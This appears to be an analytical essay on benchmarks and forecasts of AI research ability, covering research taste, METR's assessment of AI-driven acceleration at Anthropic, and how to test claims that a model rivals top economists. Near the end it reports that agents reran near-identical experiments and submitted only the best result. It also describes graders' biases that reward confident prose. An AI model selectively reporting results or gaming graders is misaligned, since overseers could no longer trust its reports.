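A win rate against a fixed opponent can rise steeply even when a model improves steadily, much like the share of 40-step derivations it completes. A simple formula makes it possible to allow for this. Let $d$ be a model's lead over Snyder on some scale of design quality, and suppose its win rate is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A win rate of 9% corresponds to a lead of about −2.3, and a win rate of 93% to a lead of about 2.6. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 44 months later. If the lead had grown by the same amount every month, models would have matched Snyder around the end of 2024 and reached a win rate of about 80% by December 2025.

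Almost every model released before 2026 scored below 50% on SnyderBench, so the improvement came later and faster than steady progress would imply, at least on this scale. SnyderBench gives better evidence of a sudden change than most users' impressions do, though it isn't a formal test for a capability jump.

A single new habit may explain the change. If graders nearly always reject a plain comparison of states and nearly always like a natural experiment, a model that starts proposing natural experiments can go from losing most comparisons to winning most of them. The habit is valuable, and advisers spend years teaching it, but learning it is a narrower change than becoming better at research in general.

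### Did the models really beat Snyder?

Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and social scientists have since become much stricter about evidence for causal claims. Telling graders to pretend that nobody knows the answers makes the comparison of questions fairer, but it doesn't bring an old design up to current standards. A good doctoral student today might beat some of these papers on design, having learned methods that were rare when Snyder was writing. Restricting the comparison to his recent papers would help show how much of the models' lead comes from the age of his papers.

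The comparison is also between plans and finished work. Snyder had to use elections that took place and records that somebody had kept, and a published paper includes the compromises this forced on him. A proposal can describe a perfect natural experiment before anyone has checked that the data exist. The invented minimum wage study in the previous section would have looked fine as a proposal, because its flaw showed up in the employment figures from the year before. Condensing a paper may also remove the checks that made its design convincing.

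The 22 summaries probably helped the models with format and style. They could also have helped the models choose questions by showing what a respected scholar finds interesting, but they may have led the models to propose small variations on papers they had just read. A doctoral student who had read only one adviser's papers might do the same. Repeating the test without the summaries, or with papers by several scholars, would show whether the summaries affected the choice of questions.

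These problems make it risky to conclude that models now design studies better than a leading expert. They explain much less of the 2026 models' lead over GPT-4, since every model faced the same opponent and had the same examples.

Using AI graders raises a separate concern about bias. *DesignTaste* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who examined AI judges' biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own output. The order of items can also undermine a pairwise test. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot test of taste in visual design in which the preferred item came first 95.6% of the time, so a program that always picked the first item would have appeared to have expert taste. Randomising the order fixes this fault, but not an AI grader's bias towards prose that resembles its own.

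On study design, though, people and AI graders both preferred the newest models' proposals, so AI bias can't be the whole explanation. Confident writing may have impressed the doctoral candidates too, but they had been trained to look for flaws in a design.

The results on contribution are much less certain. With only 15 proposals per model, a model that truly matches Snyder could score anywhere from about 25% to 75% if the proposals vary a lot in quality. Fable 5.1 was the only model clearly above 50%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was not. Anthropic may have changed something that made the newer model worse at choosing questions, but luck in one or both sets of proposals is at least as plausible.

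### What it means that the graders disagreed

Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. Such disagreement pulls every score towards 50%. If graders choose at random on four pairs out of five and judge the fifth correctly, a model whose questions are better 90% of the time will score only 58%. A score near 50% could therefore hide a large difference in either direction.

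But disagreement doesn't explain why most models scored below 50%, since random choices would put about as many models above 50% as below it. The graders could share a slight preference for Snyder's questions and still agree barely more often than chance. If each grader independently preferred his question in 60% of pairs, two graders would agree on 52% of pairs, and the models would score 40%. The shortfall may therefore be real, even though the graders agree too little to settle which of two particular questions is better.

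Hall and Myers suggest that research questions might be what the economist Alex Imas calls "relational goods", which people value because a human made them. A jumper knitted by a grandmother is worth more to its owner than an identical one from a factory. If research questions are like that, a model could never catch up with human researchers by asking better ones.

Their experiment is poor evidence for this, because the graders didn't know who had written each proposal. They could not have preferred Snyder's questions because a human wrote them unless they had guessed, perhaps from the style. A direct test would show the same question to different graders, telling some that a scholar wrote it and others that a model did. If the label changed the grades, part of the question's value would depend on who asked it.

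I find a weaker version of the idea more convincing. A question becomes important partly because other people take it up, and they are more likely to do so when someone they respect has committed several years to it. A young economist choosing a topic also needs future referees and co-authors to care about it. This would give a well-known scholar an advantage over a model, and over an unknown student with the same question. The advantage would fade if models built up a record of choosing questions that proved fruitful.

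Some questions can be better than others even when a few graders disagree about which. *TASTE* reports 77% agreement on pairs the researchers felt strongly about, although discussion may have raised that figure partly by letting confident people persuade the others. AI safety researchers also share a fairly definite goal, unlike students of American politics, who want to know many different things. A field's later work can settle some disputes that graders can't settle in advance, as with the prize-level standard.

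### Choosing experiments once the question is fixed

Hall and Myers contrast their results with a chart from a group called P-Zero, which they take to show that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025. The same figures appear in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which gives a model a fixed problem and tests how well it designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. *TasteVal* does not test the choice of interesting problems, although Sherburn includes that in the definition of research taste.

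The test has eight open-ended tasks of the sort that leading AI companies work on. Each model acts as the researcher, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments and reports back. This stops a model from scoring well just because it writes better code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

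The score is a compute multiplier. A model has a multiplier of two if its experiments reach the same result as the expert's with half the compute. This measure makes sense for AI research, where compute is expensive. *TastyBench* also argues that a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same machines.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. So the best model probably chooses experiments more efficiently than good human researchers on these tasks, but the size of its lead is unclear because there were only eight tasks.

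The growth rate is even less certain. Multipliers doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. A doubling time of 3.0 months means an eightfold increase over nine months, but the interval allows for an increase of about 3.5-fold to 39-fold.

Sherburn also found no break in the trend when measuring the quality of the final results. Performance on that measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be right. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 60 after 40 hours of computing, and one model does the same. Its successor reaches 60 after 20 hours, but then improves little and finishes at 62. The successor's multiplier is twice as high, but its final score is only about 3% higher.

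Which measure matters more depends on the user. A company with a long queue of experiments would gain a lot from halving the computing each one needs. The final scores matter more to someone who wants a result that no person could reach, and their improvement has not sped up. Owen and Bye also found that models performed much worse when they had to invent a training method than when they had to work efficiently on a set problem.

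Models appear to be worse at choosing experiments in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents could decide what a laboratory should do next. It took 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics, gave agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, and withheld what it decided. It then graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the real decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus 5.5 about 35.

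The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Yet a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge, and doctoral advisers often give such hints. A scientist who already suspects where the problem lies may therefore find the same agents much more useful than *LabBench* suggests.

Some of the agents' answers that were marked wrong may have been good ideas, because the criteria came from one laboratory's decisions, and laboratories make mistakes. The agents also had to commit to a single step. In *TasteVal*, a model could run an experiment, see it fail and try another, so a poor first choice mattered much less. This may explain part of the gap between the two tests. Another part may be that AI companies have more reason to train their models for AI research than for drug discovery.

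### METR's tasks without a clear answer

METR has tried to measure judgement more directly. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. The tests included two tasks that no program can grade reliably.

One was the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, in which METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. An evaluation is useful only if it measures something worth knowing, so this task comes closer to choosing a question than anything in *TasteVal*. That makes the models' failure a bad result, especially as the best models can already do most of the engineering an evaluation needs. But most people's first ideas for an evaluation are probably not worth building either, so it also matters what proportion of human proposals METR's staff would find useful.

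The other task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. As in *TASTE*, the models judge existing work instead of producing their own. People disagree about philosophy at least as much as about political science, so a model's low score could partly reflect unusual opinions instead of poor reasoning.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the shadow evaluations, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. One clear advantage of the evaluation-design task over SnyderBench is that METR's staff build evaluations and know which ones they need, whereas a doctoral candidate grading a stranger's proposal has no particular use for the answer.

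## What explains the recent gains, and will they continue?

AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, yet two months later METR reported that none of the evaluations models designed was useful to its staff. A good explanation of the recent gains has to account for this unevenness. AI companies have changed several things at once and publish too little about their training for outsiders to measure each effect separately, but each candidate cause would lead us to expect different results.

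### Larger training runs and rewards for correct answers

A larger training run uses more computing power, usually to train a bigger model on more text. This improves predictions of nearly everything in the text, so it should help judgement as well as proof. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to extra computing power, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

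However, larger training runs have not reliably produced sudden jumps in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought that bigger runs and much more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress that year. Companies did both, and METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Progress clearly sped up, but without very large jumps.

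Each gain also costs more than it used to. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes a chart in which $1 billion of AI spending bought 6.58 points on a capability index in 2024 but only 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026. Companies have made up for this by spending more, partly funded by revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Three years of eightfold growth would multiply revenue by 512, so that rate can't last long.

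If the gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, they should be much more uneven. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. In 64 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and training can then make the successful reasoning more likely. A program can grade the answers, so the company can repeat this for huge numbers of problems.

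Judgement gives a weaker training signal than work that can be checked. If a grader picks the better of two research questions 60% of the time, right choices outnumber wrong ones by 20 percentage points, a fifth of a perfect checker's margin. Random errors average out with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the company needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons to make up the difference. If the grader's errors are systematic, such as a preference for confident prose, more comparisons just teach the model to write confidently.

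Fortune (2026) reports that Google, for example, spent much of the year moving researchers and compute towards coding, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash followed months of investment in coding and reinforcement learning. But checkable rewards can't easily explain why models also became much better at designing political science studies, which no program can grade. Either skill at mathematics and code carries over to study design, or companies have found useful ways to reward work without a definite answer.

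### More attempts, more agents and automatic checks

More computation per question lets a model explore more approaches before it answers. The benefit depends on whether it can recognise the best one. If ten drafts vary in quality, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality captures only part of that:

$$\text{gain} = 1.54\,r$$

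When a model picks the best of ten drafts, the average gain in quality is about 1.4 standard deviations if its scores have a 0.9 correlation with the drafts' true quality, but only 0.3 if the correlation is 0.2. Models have a good chance of spotting a broken proof, but choosing between research questions is closer to the 0.2 case, so extra drafts help much less there.

Parallel agents can also divide the work. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Co-Scientist, in which specialised agents generate, evaluate and refine hypotheses. It also describes a separate tool that generates and scores thousands of variations of a program. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an experimental system, Economy of Minds, in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually take on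 specialised roles. Its designers argue that better coordination rules can make a group more capable even if the individual models stay the same.

The clearest success for parallel work is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem by 10,000 agents, although OpenAI's staff chose the problem and carried ideas between groups. Proofs suit parallel work because an agent can use a lemma that another agent proved without knowing where it came from. An empirical paper is harder to divide. If one agent drops firms that closed and another interprets the employment figures, the second may never learn about the choice that made the figures misleading.

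Lean strengthens both approaches for mathematics. It catches mistakes at the step where they occur, so an agent can fix them before building on them, and it can check far more proofs than people could read. But Lean can't check whether a physicist has chosen the right approximation, and GPT-6 Astra still did extremely well on TheoPhysEval. Automatic proof checking therefore explains only part of the gains, even in technical work.

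### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Using AI to help build the next model could strengthen all of these causes. A model that writes training code, finds bugs and runs experiments lets researchers test more ideas about everything from data to harnesses. This could improve judgement too, though researchers with faster tools will still find it easiest to improve what they can measure.

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified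 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

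Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included.

The acceleration is more certain than AI's role in it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It has not published its reasons for the 80% estimate.

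Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk. The hidden evidence may strengthen the case, but METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell which they would have preferred.

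METR took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data, but it depends on companies' goodwill for this kind of access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may appeal to investors. But its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and crossing it invites scrutiny.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models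 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

According to Decrypt's summary, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found, by contrast, no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

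On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this meant AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

AI can be a major factor in this year's gains even if the trend hasn't changed. Suppose new ideas have become harder to find, so without AI the same researchers would make 30% less progress this year than last year. If AI makes up the difference, progress continues at the same rate. Faster releases are also consistent with steady progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

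Google had a reason to give each account where it did. A finding of no acceleration is reassuring in a safety report. The interview came after a year in which Google had seemed to be behind, and in September Fortune was still asking where its flagship model was. Google's underlying index is internal, like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't put the two companies on the same scale. The two companies may also really differ, and METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with that.

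### How a large gain in one skill becomes a smaller gain in research

Suppose an economics paper takes 100 days, half of them spent on proofs, code and drafting, and the other half on choosing the question, getting access to data, checking results and responding to colleagues. If AI does the first half ten times faster, the paper takes 55 days. In general, if a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

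$$\frac{1}{1-f+f/s}$$

The speed-up here is 1.8. Even if the first half took no time, the economist would work only twice as fast. If checking the AI's output adds 20 days, the speed-up falls to 1.3.

Researchers can do better than this by changing how they work, for example by running many quick simulations instead of one slow experiment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for such substitution in estimating how much help Anthropic's researchers would need to double the overall rate of progress. AI capabilities depend on training compute and the quality of the methods. If half of earlier progress came from better methods and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate.

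Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine inputs, with equal weights:

$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With experiment compute unchanged, three times the output takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from internal models. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

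A more objective measure is the amount of code merged, and Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a personal view that others at METR disagree with, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided each line of code was worth as much as before. That condition is doubtful. According to a comment on Kwa's note, if coding used to take half of people's time and can't replace other work, they could at most double the amount of useful code they write. An eightfold increase suggests that the extra code replaces some other work, or that much of it is worth less.

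Outside AI companies, the gains look smaller still. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and the scientists estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, enough time for about 21% more work in a 40-hour week.

About 41% of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to later stages such as testing and checking. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month gains nothing from having twenty unless it gets better at picking the best ten, so research taste becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google has a commercial interest in the results because it sells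 AI. The backlog finding is somewhat more believable than the estimate of hours saved, because a growing backlog does little to promote AI.

How far output could eventually rise depends on the field. EconoTimes reports an estimate by Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all the work that isn't physical, computer science and statistics could produce up to 15 times as much research, and chemistry and biology three or four times as much. In the simple formula above, these ceilings correspond to physical work taking about 7% of the time in computer science and statistics, and 25% to 33% in chemistry and biology. Theoretical economics has little physical work, though economists still have to wait for a policy to take effect before they can study it.

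Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish competence in single tasks from coordination within organisations. According to EconoTimes, they expect better performance on tasks to change wages and prices gradually, but think employment and market concentration could change abruptly if AI agents cross a critical threshold in coordination. Something similar could happen in research. A person who has to pass results between agents, read every draft and settle every disagreement limits how much a thousand capable agents can do. Agents that coordinated reliably would remove this limit even if none of them became better at proofs. However, they would also need to be able to judge which questions are worth working on.

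### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which predicts much faster progress than the group's previous forecast. It focuses on a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think a company will probably reach it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.

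They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is more relevant to the comparison with prize-winning economists than that of a superhuman AI researcher, which would only need to be superhuman at AI research.

METR's assessment did the most to change their minds. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is also the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Under even their most aggressive earlier model, a speed-up of that size by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

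| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

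The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so an error in those figures would shift all the dates those methods produce. The February date is especially fragile because it comes from the small share of simulated futures that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required those futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

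The group said it published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it warned of possible modelling errors. It also wants companies to pause or slow frontier development, and a short forecast supports that argument. But it had not always brought its dates forward so sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight change and somewhat greater confidence in the group's forecasts. The large revision three months later shows that the group responds to evidence, but also that its earlier confidence was misplaced.

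### The case for slower progress

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with what people inferred from them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured AI's contribution to AI research, which is weak evidence of how quickly the resulting systems would surpass experts in other fields. Those fields may need data that AI companies can't collect quickly.

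Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more small experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. If extra experiments explain much of the gain, AI's share is below 80%, and the improvement depends more on buying chips than on a self-reinforcing feedback loop.

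Naam reports that, in actual use inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in either the *AI 2027* scenario or projections from test scores. The gap between performance on tests and in real work was therefore widening. This could understate what the models can do, because staff may still be learning which tasks to give them.

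In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts much of the case for an early date but doubts that an explosion must follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Suppose a 1% better model supplies 4% more labour, each extra 1% of labour adds 0.5% to total effort, and each extra 1% of effort makes the model 0.6% better. Multiplying these gives 1.2, so each gain leads to a larger one. If a compute shortage later cuts the 0.5% to 0.3%, the product falls to 0.72 and each gain is smaller than the last.

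METR's result is evidence against the view that limited compute would almost immediately stop extra labour from mattering. Davidson thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, and adds that some methods may work only with larger training runs, which more labour can't replace. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

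Slower progress isn't necessarily slow. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tadepalli's argument is compatible with that date, and also with AI research becoming largely automated well before AI can choose important questions in economics.

### Observations that would favour each forecast

The ECI offers a simple numerical test. The existing frontier trend would reach about 182 in mid-November 2027. If progress instead ran at twice that rate from Fable 5.2's score of 174, the best model would reach about 202. But the index consists mostly of well-specified tasks, so a high score would support the forecast for AI research more than the one for all expert work. Other observations would help to separate the two:

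| What to watch in 2027 | Favours the AI Futures Project | Favours slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pace across all developers | Rises from 1.4 towards twice the old rate | Stays near 1.4 or falls |
| Google DeepMind's code changes | Far fewer than 88% need a person | The share hardly changes |
| Growth in experiment compute slows | Progress stays fast | Progress slows with it |
| Inventing new training methods | Models match good recent human methods | Models keep recombining known ones |
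| Choosing questions and designing evaluations | Experts start using the results | Proof and code improve, but judgement lags |

The third row would be the most informative, since it separates the effect of AI labour from that of compute, which Tadepalli suspects is behind the gains. Outsiders could see this evidence only if companies published more than they do now. The last row matters most for economics. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 while models still choose dull economic questions. That would support the AI Futures Project's first forecast and Tadepalli's doubts about its second.

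## How should one test a claim that a model works like a future prize-winner?

Most people will hear about the next advance in research ability through a story, long before any index confirms it. Suppose an economist writes that she gave a new model a rough idea about pricing one evening. By midnight it had found the equilibrium, extended the result to a whole class of markets and explained why this mattered. She adds that it was like working with a future Clark medallist. She may be honest and the result may be correct, but her comparison contains five claims that need different evidence:

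| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | What her story can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model did something remarkable | Experts check the result and look for earlier versions of it | A lot, if she publishes the result |
| The model had no decisive help | Every prompt, tool call and abandoned attempt | Little without the full transcript |
| The model can do it again | New problems and a fixed number of attempts | Only that the chance is above zero |
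| Strong doctoral students could not have done it | Students working on the same problem under stated conditions | Almost nothing |
| Such episodes predict prize-level work | Years of follow-up | Nothing |

One verified success still refutes the claim that no model could do such a thing. But the whole comparison is much less certain than its best-supported part. If each of the five parts in the table is 80% likely given the ones above it, the probability that all five are true is only about 33%.

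### Tyler Cowen's challenge to stump o1

An early public attempt to settle such a claim began in December 2024, when Tyler Cowen asked o1 why macroeconomists find inflation so hard to predict. He also asked why this has made them reject monetarism, the view that the money supply largely determines inflation. Cowen posted o1's essay in Marginal Revolution's *o1 explains why you should not dismiss Fischer Black on money and prices* (2024) and added, "o1 is a very good economist. Try to stump it if you can."

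Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, took up the challenge on the website Econlib. He couldn't find o1, so he used GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. He asked what happens to the amounts of oil consumed and produced if the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on why the price rose. Both amounts rise if demand has grown and fall if supply has shrunk. GPT-4o mini answered that buyers would want less and sellers would supply more, which can't happen in equilibrium, and it did no better after several hints. Readers then asked o1, which answered correctly, and Sumner added a correction.

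The wording of the prompt also mattered. One reader, Vaidas Urba, added a request to avoid "the fallacy of reasoning from price change", the mistake GPT-4o mini had made. With that request, the larger GPT-4o gave three perfect answers and one good one in four attempts.

Sumner also graded o1's essay on inflation. He found it full of clichés, complained that it left out the interest the Federal Reserve pays on bank reserves, and concluded that o1 was not a good economist. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics* (2024) that Sumner was grading it "on the wrong issues". Sumner had asked whether inflation has become harder to predict, while the essay mainly addressed why it is hard to explain today. Cowen thought o1 had described the profession's views better than Sumner had.

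Neither economist was a neutral judge, as they had already been arguing about monetary theory. Cowen had also told o1 which side to take. Urba tried a more even-handed prompt, asking o1 to prepare for a seminar with five arguments for rejecting a form of monetarism, five against rejecting it, and a verdict. In the comments under a blog post, Sumner said he could do much better himself, but that the answer beat what many economics students would produce. This was probably the most informative result of the exchange.

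A challenge like Cowen's also attracts a biased sample of responses, because people who stump the model are more likely to post about it than people who get only good answers.

Agreeing on the questions and the marking standard beforehand would have prevented most of the dispute, provided that somebody also checked the standard for errors. Steven Landsburg gave GPT-4 an economics exam, described in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, and his own answer to one question contained an arithmetic mistake.

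### One success in how many sessions?

Selective reporting can mislead even when nobody intends it. Suppose a striking result occurs in 2% of sessions with model A and 0.5% of sessions with model B. The chance of seeing at least one in 200 sessions is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\% \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\% \quad \text{for B}$$

If people post any success, a report of one success favours A over B by only about 1.5 to 1. The 200 sessions could come from one economist or from 200 economists who each tried the model once. In the second case, the economist who posts may not know how many others saw nothing special.

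If somebody instead announces a single session beforehand and it succeeds, the result favours A over B by 4 to 1. A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is as good as A and an 80% chance that it is only as good as B. The unplanned report should raise the 20% to about 28%, while the announced success should raise it to 50%.

A full count is better still, and it can reverse the conclusion:

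| Successes in exactly 200 sessions | Which model the count favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | B, by 21 to 1 |
| 1 | B, by 5 to 1 |
| 2 | B, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 3 | A, by 3 to 1 |
| 4 | A, by 13 to 1 |

So the success slightly favours A on its own, but strongly favours B once readers learn that the other 199 sessions produced nothing.

Terence Tao's public wiki tracks AI work on Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted 57 problems there under the heading for AI working with little human help and no known comparable literature. Some of the wiki's entries are partial, incorrect or unverified, and we can't calculate a success rate from it because it doesn't record how many problems people tried. A study of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, is more useful because it covered 700 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the agent solved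 four open ones autonomously, or about 0.6%. This rate is still rough, since an AI screened the answers before experts evaluated them and may have rejected some correct proofs.

Agents can also select results themselves. In Epoch AI's test, they reran almost identical experiments and submitted the best result. Asking another model to check for such selection may not be enough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found no study that compared AI judgments of whether individual claims were honest with blind human judgments.

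### Leaks, hints and discarded answers

Contamination is hard to rule out, even when a test's organisers try to prevent it. The organisers of First Proof encrypted the answers to their first set of unpublished problems, but Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a proof nearly identical to one of the answers already existed. A sketch of the proof for another problem was in an archived copy of a contributor's website. Models solved the problem with the near-identical proof but couldn't fill the gaps in the sketch, so a leak doesn't guarantee success.

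After a success, it is just as important to check for earlier work. Tao's wiki lists 24 problems for which people found comparable literature only after an AI had produced its answer. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open problems, dropped a group theory problem because its answer was already in the literature. Even if an economist has never seen a result before, the model may have had access to it.

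Hints are easy to overlook because they are part of normal conversation. Suppose a model picks one of two answers at random, and the user asks "are you sure?" only when the answer is wrong. If the model always switches when asked, it will end up right every time without knowing anything about the question. A reader of Sumner's post tested a Claude model that also got the oil question wrong, then corrected itself when the reader named the mistake. Naming the mistake gave away most of the answer, so the correction doesn't show that the model could have found the error by itself.

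An expert can also contribute a lot by ignoring bad suggestions. Suppose a project has four stages, and at each one the model suggests three options, only one of which works. Someone who chooses at random will finish 1 time in 81. An expert who recognises the right option will finish every time, and may sincerely remember that the model led the project. For First Proof, OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). They also used expert feedback to get some proofs expanded or clarified. The model was still in training and improved during the week, so the successes didn't all come from the same version.

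Better records would help. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with Google's Co-Scientist, includes a table of which ideas the AI proposed, which the mathematician repaired and which came from the mathematician alone. It deliberately does not treat a figure such as "80% of the useful content" as a measurement. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* takes a simpler approach, printing the prompt behind each paper that came from a Paperwright request and stating that the prompt was the only human input. Paperwright also time-stamps its analysis plan before it produces results, which makes it harder to change the plan to suit them. Readers would still need to know about any runs that Furman chose not to post.

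### Fluent errors and interested witnesses

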